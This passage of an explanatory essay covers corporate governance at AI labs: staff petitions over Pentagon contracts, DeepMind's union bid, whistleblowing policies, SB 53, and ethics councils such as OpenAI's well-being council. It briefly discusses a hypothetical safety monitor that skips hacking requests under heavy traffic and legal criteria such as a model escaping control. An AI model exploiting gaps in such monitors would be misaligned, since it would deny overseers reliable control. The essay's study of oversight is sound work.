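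OpenAI signed its own deal the same day. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff objections probably contributed to that, but customers were objecting too, so nobody can tell how much.

At Google, Turner tried to find the few people whose departure would hurt the company most. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care about losing ten who were hard to replace, or just its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though he had not started the brief and it isn't clear whether the petition influenced him.

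Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal that Google could have offered the Pentagon. It would have set up a review body that could delay a contract by up to ten days, with two of its seven seats going to Google's cloud division. A yearly report to all AI employees would have disclosed any case in which executives overrode the body. This proposal was more precise than what most petitions ask for. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred Turner to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment from them.

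In late April, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. They included some 20 directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google still signed its contract shortly afterward. The contract says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, and Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

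Turner resigned. Dean left by August, though no public information links his departure to the deal. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over its military contracts. The BBC spoke to other staff who had left or were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

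Several things had changed since Maven. Google's parent company had roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 and has more than twice as many now, and the share who signed fell from about one in 20 for the Maven letter to about one in 200 for the 2026 letter. Many employees had not heard of the deal, because Google never announced it internally. Layoffs had made people more worried about their jobs. Google also had much more to lose by refusing. In 2018 it gave up one project, but in 2026 it had seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic, and rivals had already accepted similar terms. Any of these might explain the different outcome, and with only two cases it is hard to rank them.

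The Maven petition still had some influence. The New York Times reported in March 2026, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after staff protests. The court brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. So a petition can affect a later negotiation by making a customer doubt the company's reliability, even if it no longer affects the company's executives.

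| Campaign | Support | Demand | Response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Cancel the project; never build warfare technology | Contract not renewed; AI principles | Weapons pledge until February 2025 |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | Vigil, encampment and sit-in | End sales to Israel's military | Some services to one unit ended after a press report; at least six dismissals | Stricter checks in 2026, other ties remain |
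| Google and OpenAI, joint letter, 2026 | Over 600 signatures | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Both signed; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts | Both still agreed to military use |
| Google, letter to Pichai, 2026 | Over 600 signatures, later about 1,000 | Reject classified work | Contract signed | No known concession |
| Google DeepMind union bid, 2026 | 98% of voting union members | Recognition, weapons pledge, ethics body, right to refuse work | Voluntary recognition declined, then talks | Undecided in early December |

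### From petition to union

Some DeepMind staff in London concluded that they needed more permanent power. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at the lab who voted backed seeking recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. The organisers want Google to restore the weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

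DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A CWU officer complained that managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company would have to respect the ballot's result. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that organisers expected a vote soon, covering about 1,200 people.

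Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over releases. DeepMind argues that the unions could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies employees work on. UK law largely supports this view, since it can force an unwilling employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Anything more would need the company's agreement, which the unions might get by threatening a strike.

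A right to refuse work would protect an employee's conscience, but the project could continue with someone more willing, and the person most worried about it would no longer see how it was going. The right would slow a project only if many people used it or if the few who did were hard to replace.

A union at DeepMind would be the first at a leading AI lab, and nothing similar has become public at OpenAI. But OpenAI's employees have won at least one argument without a union. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe their dispute with Greg Brockman, the company's president. The dispute appears to have been about OpenAI's politics, not a model.

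### Why staff don't petition about models

There is no public record of employees petitioning an AI lab to delay or cancel a particular model because they thought it was unsafe. The cases above concern customers and uses. The closest case is probably Project Dragonfly, Google's unlaunched censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest in August 2018, and Google later dropped the project. But the employees objected to censorship rather than a technical danger, and politicians and human rights groups objected too.

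One reason is that staff can judge a customer more easily than a model. Anyone at Google could form a view on drone warfare from the news. An employee would need to see test results to object to a model's hacking ability, and few people outside the safety team may have them in the last weeks before a launch. Turner's 250 signatures in a day or two show that staff can organise quickly enough to affect a launch, but only if they know there is something to object to.

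Another reason may be that employees own shares in the company. One military contract hardly changes the value of those shares, so opposing it costs staff little, but delaying the company's main new model could cost them much more. If this is right, staff will be least willing to petition about the releases that matter most to the company.

Such petitions may have circulated inside a lab without being leaked. Individuals have raised safety concerns, and three people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say it punished them for doing so, which OpenAI denies (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

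### The campaigns that nobody records

As with safety teams' objections, the known petitions are a poor guide to how often petitions succeed, because people remember the ones that worked. Project Maven appears in almost every account of activism at technology companies, while Turner mentions only in passing that Google had ignored a large petition about its immigration contracts. Employees may also petition only when they think they have a chance.

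Research on the subject has the same problem. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns and attributed their success to a strong shared culture and high demand for scarce AI specialists. His explanation fits Maven well, but testing it would also require knowing how often equally united and sought-after staff failed.

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with people instead of campaigns. They surveyed 115 software engineers and others in the field about their ethical concerns, and interviewed 21. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because of their insecure position and their employers' incentives. People with an ethical complaint may have been more likely to take part, so the study doesn't show how common such concerns are. It does suggest that few of engineers'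 concerns become public campaigns, and that those that do are unusually successful.

### Should staff have more power?

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan identify three grounds on which workers claim a say over an AI system: it affects them, it is a product of their labour, or they know it closely. The third is the most useful for release decisions, because workers' knowledge could help a lab avoid mistakes. An engineer may know that a monitor often fails or that a team skipped a test, and directors may have no other way to find out.

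Staff also have more leverage than most outsiders. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is so worried about losing researchers that it has not had layoffs in years. Liguori's public criticism led the company to consider amending contracts that barred researchers from ever disparaging it. The concession was modest, but it could help later objections get heard.

But these advantages don't make a large group of staff a good judge of a release. Employees who own shares lose money when a release is stopped unnecessarily, so they may favor releasing, as executives do. Unlike directors, staff have no legal duty to oversee the company, and neither group answers to the public. Staff may also side with the chief executive against the board, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Giving staff a vote on releases might therefore lead to more of them.

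Signatures also aren't independent. Turner found potential signatories by noting who had reacted with a heart to his posts, which is a sensible way to organise a petition, but those people may not represent staff opinion. Later signatories can see that respected colleagues have signed, and may trust them instead of checking the facts. In a company where almost everyone has signed, refusing can be uncomfortable.

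### When AI does more of the work

Belfield's explanation implies that staff will lose influence if their skills become less scarce. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan in May said this was already happening, because automation was reducing headcounts across the industry and making protests like the one against Project Maven harder to organize.

Automation could weaken a threat by staff to leave. If 100 of a lab's 1,000 engineers left and AI agents could take over 80% of their work, the lab would lose the work of 20 people, or 2% of its total, instead of 10%. But automation could also make the remaining staff more powerful for a while. If the lab had already cut its engineers to 200, and agents could not yet replace the engineers who supervised them, losing 100 people could remove half of its human supervision.

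Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI agents can do the jobs of the people who object. Power would probably shift first to a few senior researchers, which would favour Turner's approach over a mass petition. It could then shift away from them too. Fewer people would also see the work directly, so a lab could lose some of the informal warnings that staff now provide, even if all staff kept the right to complain.

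DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn they want a union now, before companies can argue that automation has made researchers replaceable. Liguori said the lab could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, its main AI model, though she did not think a strike was close. If the organisers are right about automation, they have limited time to use this leverage to win written rights. What happened to Google's weapons pledge suggests that staff should also have a say in any later change to those rights.

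## How does one employee's warning reach the people who decide?

A petition needs many people who share a concern, but sometimes only one person knows about a problem. Suppose an engineer discovers, two weeks before a launch, that the monitor meant to catch hacking requests skips some of them when traffic is heavy. The chief executive would probably want to know, but he will find out only if the engineer reports the problem and everyone in the chain between the two of them passes the warning on.

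Even if most people do their part, many warnings never reach the chief executive. If the engineer reports 80% of problems, and each of three people in the chain passes on 80% of what they hear, the chief executive learns of 41% of the problems. A second route through three other people would raise that to 61%, if the two routes fail independently, but adding routes can't help with problems the engineer never reports.

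### Why employees stay silent

Employees sometimes expose problems that official watchdogs miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They searched the news coverage of each case, about 800 articles on average, to find who had first brought the fraud to light. Employees had exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, 7%. The employees' true share may be higher, because the method credits the newspaper when an employee secretly tipped it off.

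Of the employees who were named, 82% said that, as a result of speaking up, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. The study covers only employees who decided that speaking up was worth the risk, so it can't show how many others stayed silent.

People also fear penalties smaller than dismissal. Most of the 40 employees Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed for a 2003 study said they had at some point kept a concern from a supervisor. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would think badly of them and that this would damage relationships they valued. An engineer who delays a launch her colleagues have worked on for months has similar reasons to worry, even if her job is safe.

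Others stay silent because they expect management to do nothing, a reason that Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* also discusses. A lab can strengthen that expectation without punishing anyone. If OpenAI had never admitted it was wrong to overrule its testers on GPT-4o in April 2025, those testers would have had less reason to speak up the next time.

### The manager and the safety team

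Most people raise a concern inside their own company first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of its whistleblower award winners had first tried to resolve the problem internally. The engineer would probably start with her manager.

If an employee reports a fault to a manager whose promotion depends on the launch, he has a reason to treat it as minor. Without lying or threatening her, he can ask for more data or list the fault among the bugs to fix after launch. OpenAI's policy requires managers to escalate concerns promptly, but an employee can't easily tell whether her manager did.

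A warning can also stop because nobody is clearly responsible for it. One team may run the monitor, another may have relied on it when judging the model's safeguards, and a third may manage the launch. Each could reasonably assume another is handling the fault.

The safety team is more likely to understand why the fault matters, but it can only advise on the release, and it may not have time to investigate if it is rushing to finish its own tests. It may also have good reason not to pass the warning on, for example if the chief executive already knows about the fault and a second monitor catches what the first one skips. Unless someone explains this to the engineer, she can't tell whether the team considered her warning or neglected it.

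### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

An employee who gives up on her company may want to leave and speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after the news site Vox reported on it.

On 4 June, current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* lists the four principles they wanted companies to adopt. Companies would not enforce agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism. They would create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations. They would let staff discuss risks publicly as long as the staff protected trade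 secrets. And they would not retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. The hotline, then about two months old, met only part of the second request, because OpenAI ran it and the signatories wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company.

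In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported, citing The Washington Post. The same month, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

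### Reporting channels inside the labs

For a long time, outsiders could not compare the labs' internal channels because most labs kept their policies private. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed labs in late 2025 for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI had a public policy, xAI had a private one, and the Chinese lab Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic has since published a policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

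| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover other matters |
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and other workers | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through an outside vendor, NAVEX |
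| Who receives reports | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Retaliation | Banned, including isolating someone or cutting their duties | Banned |

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had given OpenAI detailed feedback on the old version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

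OpenAI's policy treats misconduct reports differently from safety concerns. If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two working days, checks that whoever handles it has no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the policy sets no deadline and mentions no conflict-of-interest check. Compliance discusses the concern with experts and may send it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation".

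The review checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. This is a sensible aim, because Compliance doesn't have to decide whether the model is too dangerous, only whether the chief executive knew about the faulty monitor. But Compliance depends on experts to understand the report, and the best-informed experts may be the people who built the monitor or want the launch. They could conclude that leadership already knows enough, and the board would never hear about the report.

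Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives employees' reports and also approves deployment decisions between Risk Reports, so an employee who thinks a launch broke the policy might be complaining to the person who approved it. Anthropic's scaling policy has provided for sending reports about the officer's own conduct to the board, but it isn't obvious that this would cover a dispute over how the officer interpreted the policy.

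The labs have met some of the 2024 letter's requests better than others. OpenAI now tells staff that they may go to regulators or Congress without informing the company first. But it still lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so the employees who told reporters about the rushed tests of GPT-4o would probably have broken the current policy. The policy protects staff who go public only under narrow exceptions in EU law, such as an imminent danger to the public.

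Even a good policy fails if staff don't use it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy. The dispute over whether OpenAI punished three former employees for raising safety concerns may also discourage others, whichever side is right.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI staff their first specific protection in US state law. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a large developer to let certain employees report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act anonymously inside the company. Every month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, directors then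 have a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

These employees can also report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. All employees are protected when they report a breach of the law. Only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear whether that means a few members of the safety team or much of the company. Contractors and outside evaluators are not protected under either tier, although labs often rely on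 them for safety testing.

The danger must also involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A cyberattack that people direct doesn't count, however large it is. The engineer's monitor is supposed to catch customers who ask for help with hacking, so its failure might not qualify.

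She may have a better case under the other tier. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if the lab promised working monitors in its framework, she could report a breach of the law. Staff can therefore report much more when a lab makes specific promises than when it promises only to take "appropriate" measures.

Even a protected warning may not lead a regulator to act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change course. Understanding the reports will also take expertise. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

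The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects more people, covering contractors and suppliers as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, though some member states may lag behind, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. AIWI says the directive protects people whose contracts fall under EU law, which would exclude most staff in San Francisco. Those staff can still report anonymously to the EU's AI Office and answer its questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

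The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, covers more kinds of danger than SB 53, including hacking that people direct. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives authorities well-founded information about large-scale risks, but a company could show a healthy culture in other ways.

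New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, has lost its whistleblower protections. It originally protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that lawmakers removed that section in March, before the act takes effect in January 2027. The removal matters less because New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's and can cover a serious danger to even one person. But lawmakers also removed the act's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, so a New York employee who reported such a release could no longer cite that ban.

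In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect current and former AI workers nationwide who report security vulnerabilities or violations. In June 2026 it was still in the committee that first received it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
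|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents | Catastrophic danger, even if legal | In force |
| California, SB 53 and general law | All employees, but not contractors | Breaches of law, including of a large lab's own framework | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and suppliers under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies since August 2026, with possible delays |
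| EU code of practice | Anyone who worked for the company and informs authorities | Large-scale risks, on reasonable grounds | Voluntary |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal bill | Current and former AI workers | Security vulnerabilities and violations | In committee in June 2026 |

Protection from retaliation may not persuade many people to speak up. The US gave whistleblowers at listed companies new protection in 2002, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had an effect, though their data covered only about the first two years. Financial rewards appeared to work better. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and successful whistleblowers in the study received $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds,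 compared with 14% in other industries.

None of the laws in the table offers such a reward. A reward for AI warnings would be hard to design, because the best warnings prevent the harm and leave no money to recover. Rewards could also encourage people to report weak suspicions. But a lab employee may own shares worth millions, and California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so her own lawsuit would probably deter the company more than the fine.

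### Why many reports can be a good sign

If a board receives 30 reports in a quarter, it could mean that something is badly wrong or that staff trust the channel. Suppose one lab has ten serious problems and its staff report 80% of them, while another has 20 and its staff report 20%. The first lab's board receives eight reports and the second's receives four, although the second lab has 16 unreported problems and the first has two.

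Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested which explanation better fits ordinary companies. They analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms, and compared how actively each firm used its system, measured partly by the number of reports, with later lawsuits. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in their post *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer material lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. More internal reports were not associated with more reports to regulators.

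The study shows a correlation, and well-run firms may have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. But if the number of reports mainly reflected how much was wrong at a firm, firms with more reports should have been sued more. According to NAVEX Global (2018), the hotline company that supplied the data, compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams aimed for zero reports. A firm can reach that goal by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

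Fast-growing firms and those with weak internal controls used their whistleblowing systems less, according to a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. AI labs are growing extremely fast, so a lab's directors should worry if its hotline receives few reports. They could find out more with an anonymous staff survey, which the EU code suggests. If staff know about the hotline and say they would use it, the lack of reports probably means there are few problems.

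### How a dangerous model differs from a fraud

The research on fraud may not apply well to AI releases, because an employee who sees false accounts knows of something that has already happened and is clearly illegal, while the danger of a new model is a forecast, often a disputed one. Reporting channels should therefore work best for facts that the decision-makers lack, such as a skipped test, a broken monitor or a false statement to the board. They are less suited to an employee who knows only what everyone else knows and thinks the risk is too high. NASA and the US nuclear regulator have separate formal dissent procedures for such disagreements.

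Dyck and colleagues also could not measure how many employees had accused an innocent company, because they deliberately removed weak cases from their fraud study's sample. In the earlier worked example, only 27% of a fairly good reviewer's objections concerned a dangerous release. An employee who sees only part of the evidence might do worse, so it would make sense for her report to guarantee a quick check and an answer, but not to stop the launch by itself.

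Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success for a lab. They reflect problems such as harassment or accounting errors, which are common enough for researchers to compare firms. A lab could handle all of those well and still miss the most important warning.

Fraud can go on for years, so reporting it may still do a lot of good even if the company takes months to act. A release can leave much less time. GPT-6 Astra launched two days after it was rated Critical. California requires at least monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. A lab can move faster, but one that did only the minimum could launch with the engineer's faulty monitor before either was due.

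## Do ethics councils and advisory panels change decisions?

A hotline works only if an employee notices a problem and dares to report it. A company can also ask an ethics council or other standing panel of experts for its opinion, so that nobody has to volunteer an objection. If the panel's members are outsiders, their careers don't depend on the launch. But these panels usually know only what the company tells them, and they can usually only advise.

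OpenAI has a council that advises it on users' mental health. In January 2026 the council reportedly unanimously opposed a planned feature, but OpenAI carried on with it. OpenAI shelved the feature in March, for reasons that may have had little to do with the council.

### How to design a council

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces, including what the council should do. It could advise the directors, review releases and research papers, help assess risks, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers. Reviewing releases is attractive because the company can still withhold a dangerous model at that point. Helping with risk assessments could backfire if other teams then relax their own checks, especially if the council only has time for a quick look.

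A council can be part of the company or a separate organisation under contract. Members of an internal council find things out more easily because they know whom to ask, but management can disband the council or punish members who object. An external council is more independent but needs longer to learn how the company works. A contract can make its decisions binding, though Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give up that much control.

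The choice of the first members can determine whether a council survives, so the paper suggests leaving it to a formation committee with enough time and expertise. If the council then picks its own new members, the company can't gradually fill it with friends. The company also shouldn't be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions. Most of the councils in the paper had 10 to 20 members. Members need enough time for the work, but none of the external councils seemed to require full-time work. One met officially only twice a year, which is far too little to examine a complicated model before its launch.

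A council that needs a large majority or a high quorum will often fail to decide anything. A deadlock could let a dangerous model through if launches go ahead unless the council objects, or block an acceptable one if the council has to approve first. A council that can meet only when the company invites it may also miss an emergency.

A council can't physically stop a launch, even if its decisions are binding. If the company breaks its contract with the council, at worst it may legally owe compensation. The contract could also let the directors overrule the council, for example by a majority as large as the council's own. An advisory council can still publish its views, and its members can resign. Staff or shareholders may then take up the issue.

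A company can mislead a council without lying to it, by sending evidence late or burying the important part in a long document. Unlike embedded assessors, council members mostly can't look for themselves. Schuett and colleagues advise them to check what management says against other sources, such as internal auditors and a few trusted employees. Funding is another weak point, because a company that pays its council directly can threaten to stop. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance.

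### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI began informally consulting experts on mental health and young people in early 2025. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it wrote that these experts would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". On 14 October it introduced them as the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, the council had eight members, mostly researchers in psychology and the use of technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promises regular check-ins and meetings, but mentions no vote on launches and no right for the council to publish its views.

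Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025 and then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

In January OpenAI briefed the council on its progress toward allowing erotic chats in ChatGPT, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that the chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways to access them. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

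The worry about minors was well founded, because OpenAI's age-estimation software at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million could have reached the erotic chats. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

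OpenAI intended its erotic ChatGPT feature to offer only text at launch. But employees still worried about compulsive use, users drifting towards more extreme material, and chats replacing real relationships, among other things. Engineers also struggled to build the feature because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When they added such content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

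In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, saying it had more important work to do. The Journal then revealed the council's opposition. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed this. Some employees had questioned how the feature served the company's mission, and some investors thought the "relatively small upside" did not justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that people inside the company had also discussed scrapping the project. In September adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

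### What did the council change?

OpenAI did not change its plan when it heard the council's objection. Adult mode had already missed its December date, and the next delay came about two months later. OpenAI had other reasons to wait. The age checks and the training were going badly, and at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

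The council may have had an indirect effect. OpenAI delayed the feature while debating whether to release it at all, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Android Authority reports that the internal objections were about unhealthy attachment and exposure of minors, the two points the council had raised. Staff may have taken these arguments from the council, but the arguments are obvious enough that staff could have thought of them on their own.

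The Journal's report probably added pressure too. If another user died, a unanimous warning from OpenAI's own chosen experts would look very bad in court. But the council had not published the warning, and outsiders learned of it only through the press.

The council's members have had a clearer influence on smaller matters. OpenAI consulted some of them about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and it credits them with shaping the tone of those messages. So there is better evidence that OpenAI followed advice on how to build something than advice not to build it. OpenAI's page about the council later listed only six members, leaving out Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. The page gives no reason for their absence, which may have nothing to do with adult mode.

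### Councils at other companies

Google announced an external council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later. The council was supposed to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. But employees petitioned Google to remove two of the eight members because of their views or backgrounds, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set the council up. The case shows how badly a poor choice of members can go, but the council never advised on a product, so it's unclear whether Google would have listened.

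In 2019 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition in the cameras. Three years later it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned publicly. Reuters reported that Axon halted the project at about the same time. The members may have had more influence by resigning than by advising, though they could resign only once. Axon then created a new council that, according to Schuett and colleagues, gives feedback on a limited number of products.

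Meta's Oversight Board has the binding power that these councils lacked. A majority of the members present can overrule Meta's decision to remove a post from Facebook or Instagram, or to leave one up. In 2023 the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, and Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding. But its power covers individual pieces of content, so the board can't use it to stop Meta from releasing a model.

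In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document was more than 200 pages long, so the ethicist may have missed the passages. An executive could not have known from the approval whether anyone had thought carefully about the part on children.

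Microsoft employees must report a project to an internal sensitive-uses team if it could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, injure them or threaten their human rights. The team can then set conditions that go beyond Microsoft's normal rules. Microsoft has written that one review led it to restrict who could use a tool that imitates people's voices. It also reported that the team received about 300 cases in 2023.

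A written rule determines which projects need review in this process, so review doesn't depend on an executive wanting advice. Employees still have to follow the rule, and Microsoft reportedly deployed GPT-4 in India without waiting for its joint review with OpenAI. The sensitive-uses team also works for Microsoft, so it is no more independent than a lab's safety team.

| Council | Its power | What happened |
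|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | Private advice | OpenAI continued with adult mode, then shelved it after staff and investors also objected |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Advice, with planned public summaries | Google dissolved it after about a week |
| Axon's ethics board | Advice, with public reports | Axon followed it on facial recognition, then bypassed it on drones |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding decisions on content | It can overrule Meta on posts, but not on model releases |
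| Microsoft's sensitive-uses team | Conditions on projects that meet a written rule | It received about 300 cases in 2023 |

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Companies' councils have had too few public disputes for anyone to calculate how often they succeed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record. Before deciding whether to approve a medicine, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, and it is free to ignore the result. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021.

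FDA advisory committees voted in favour of 147 new drugs, and by November 2022 the FDA had approved 142 of them (97%). The committees voted against another 60, and the FDA had approved 20 of those (33%).

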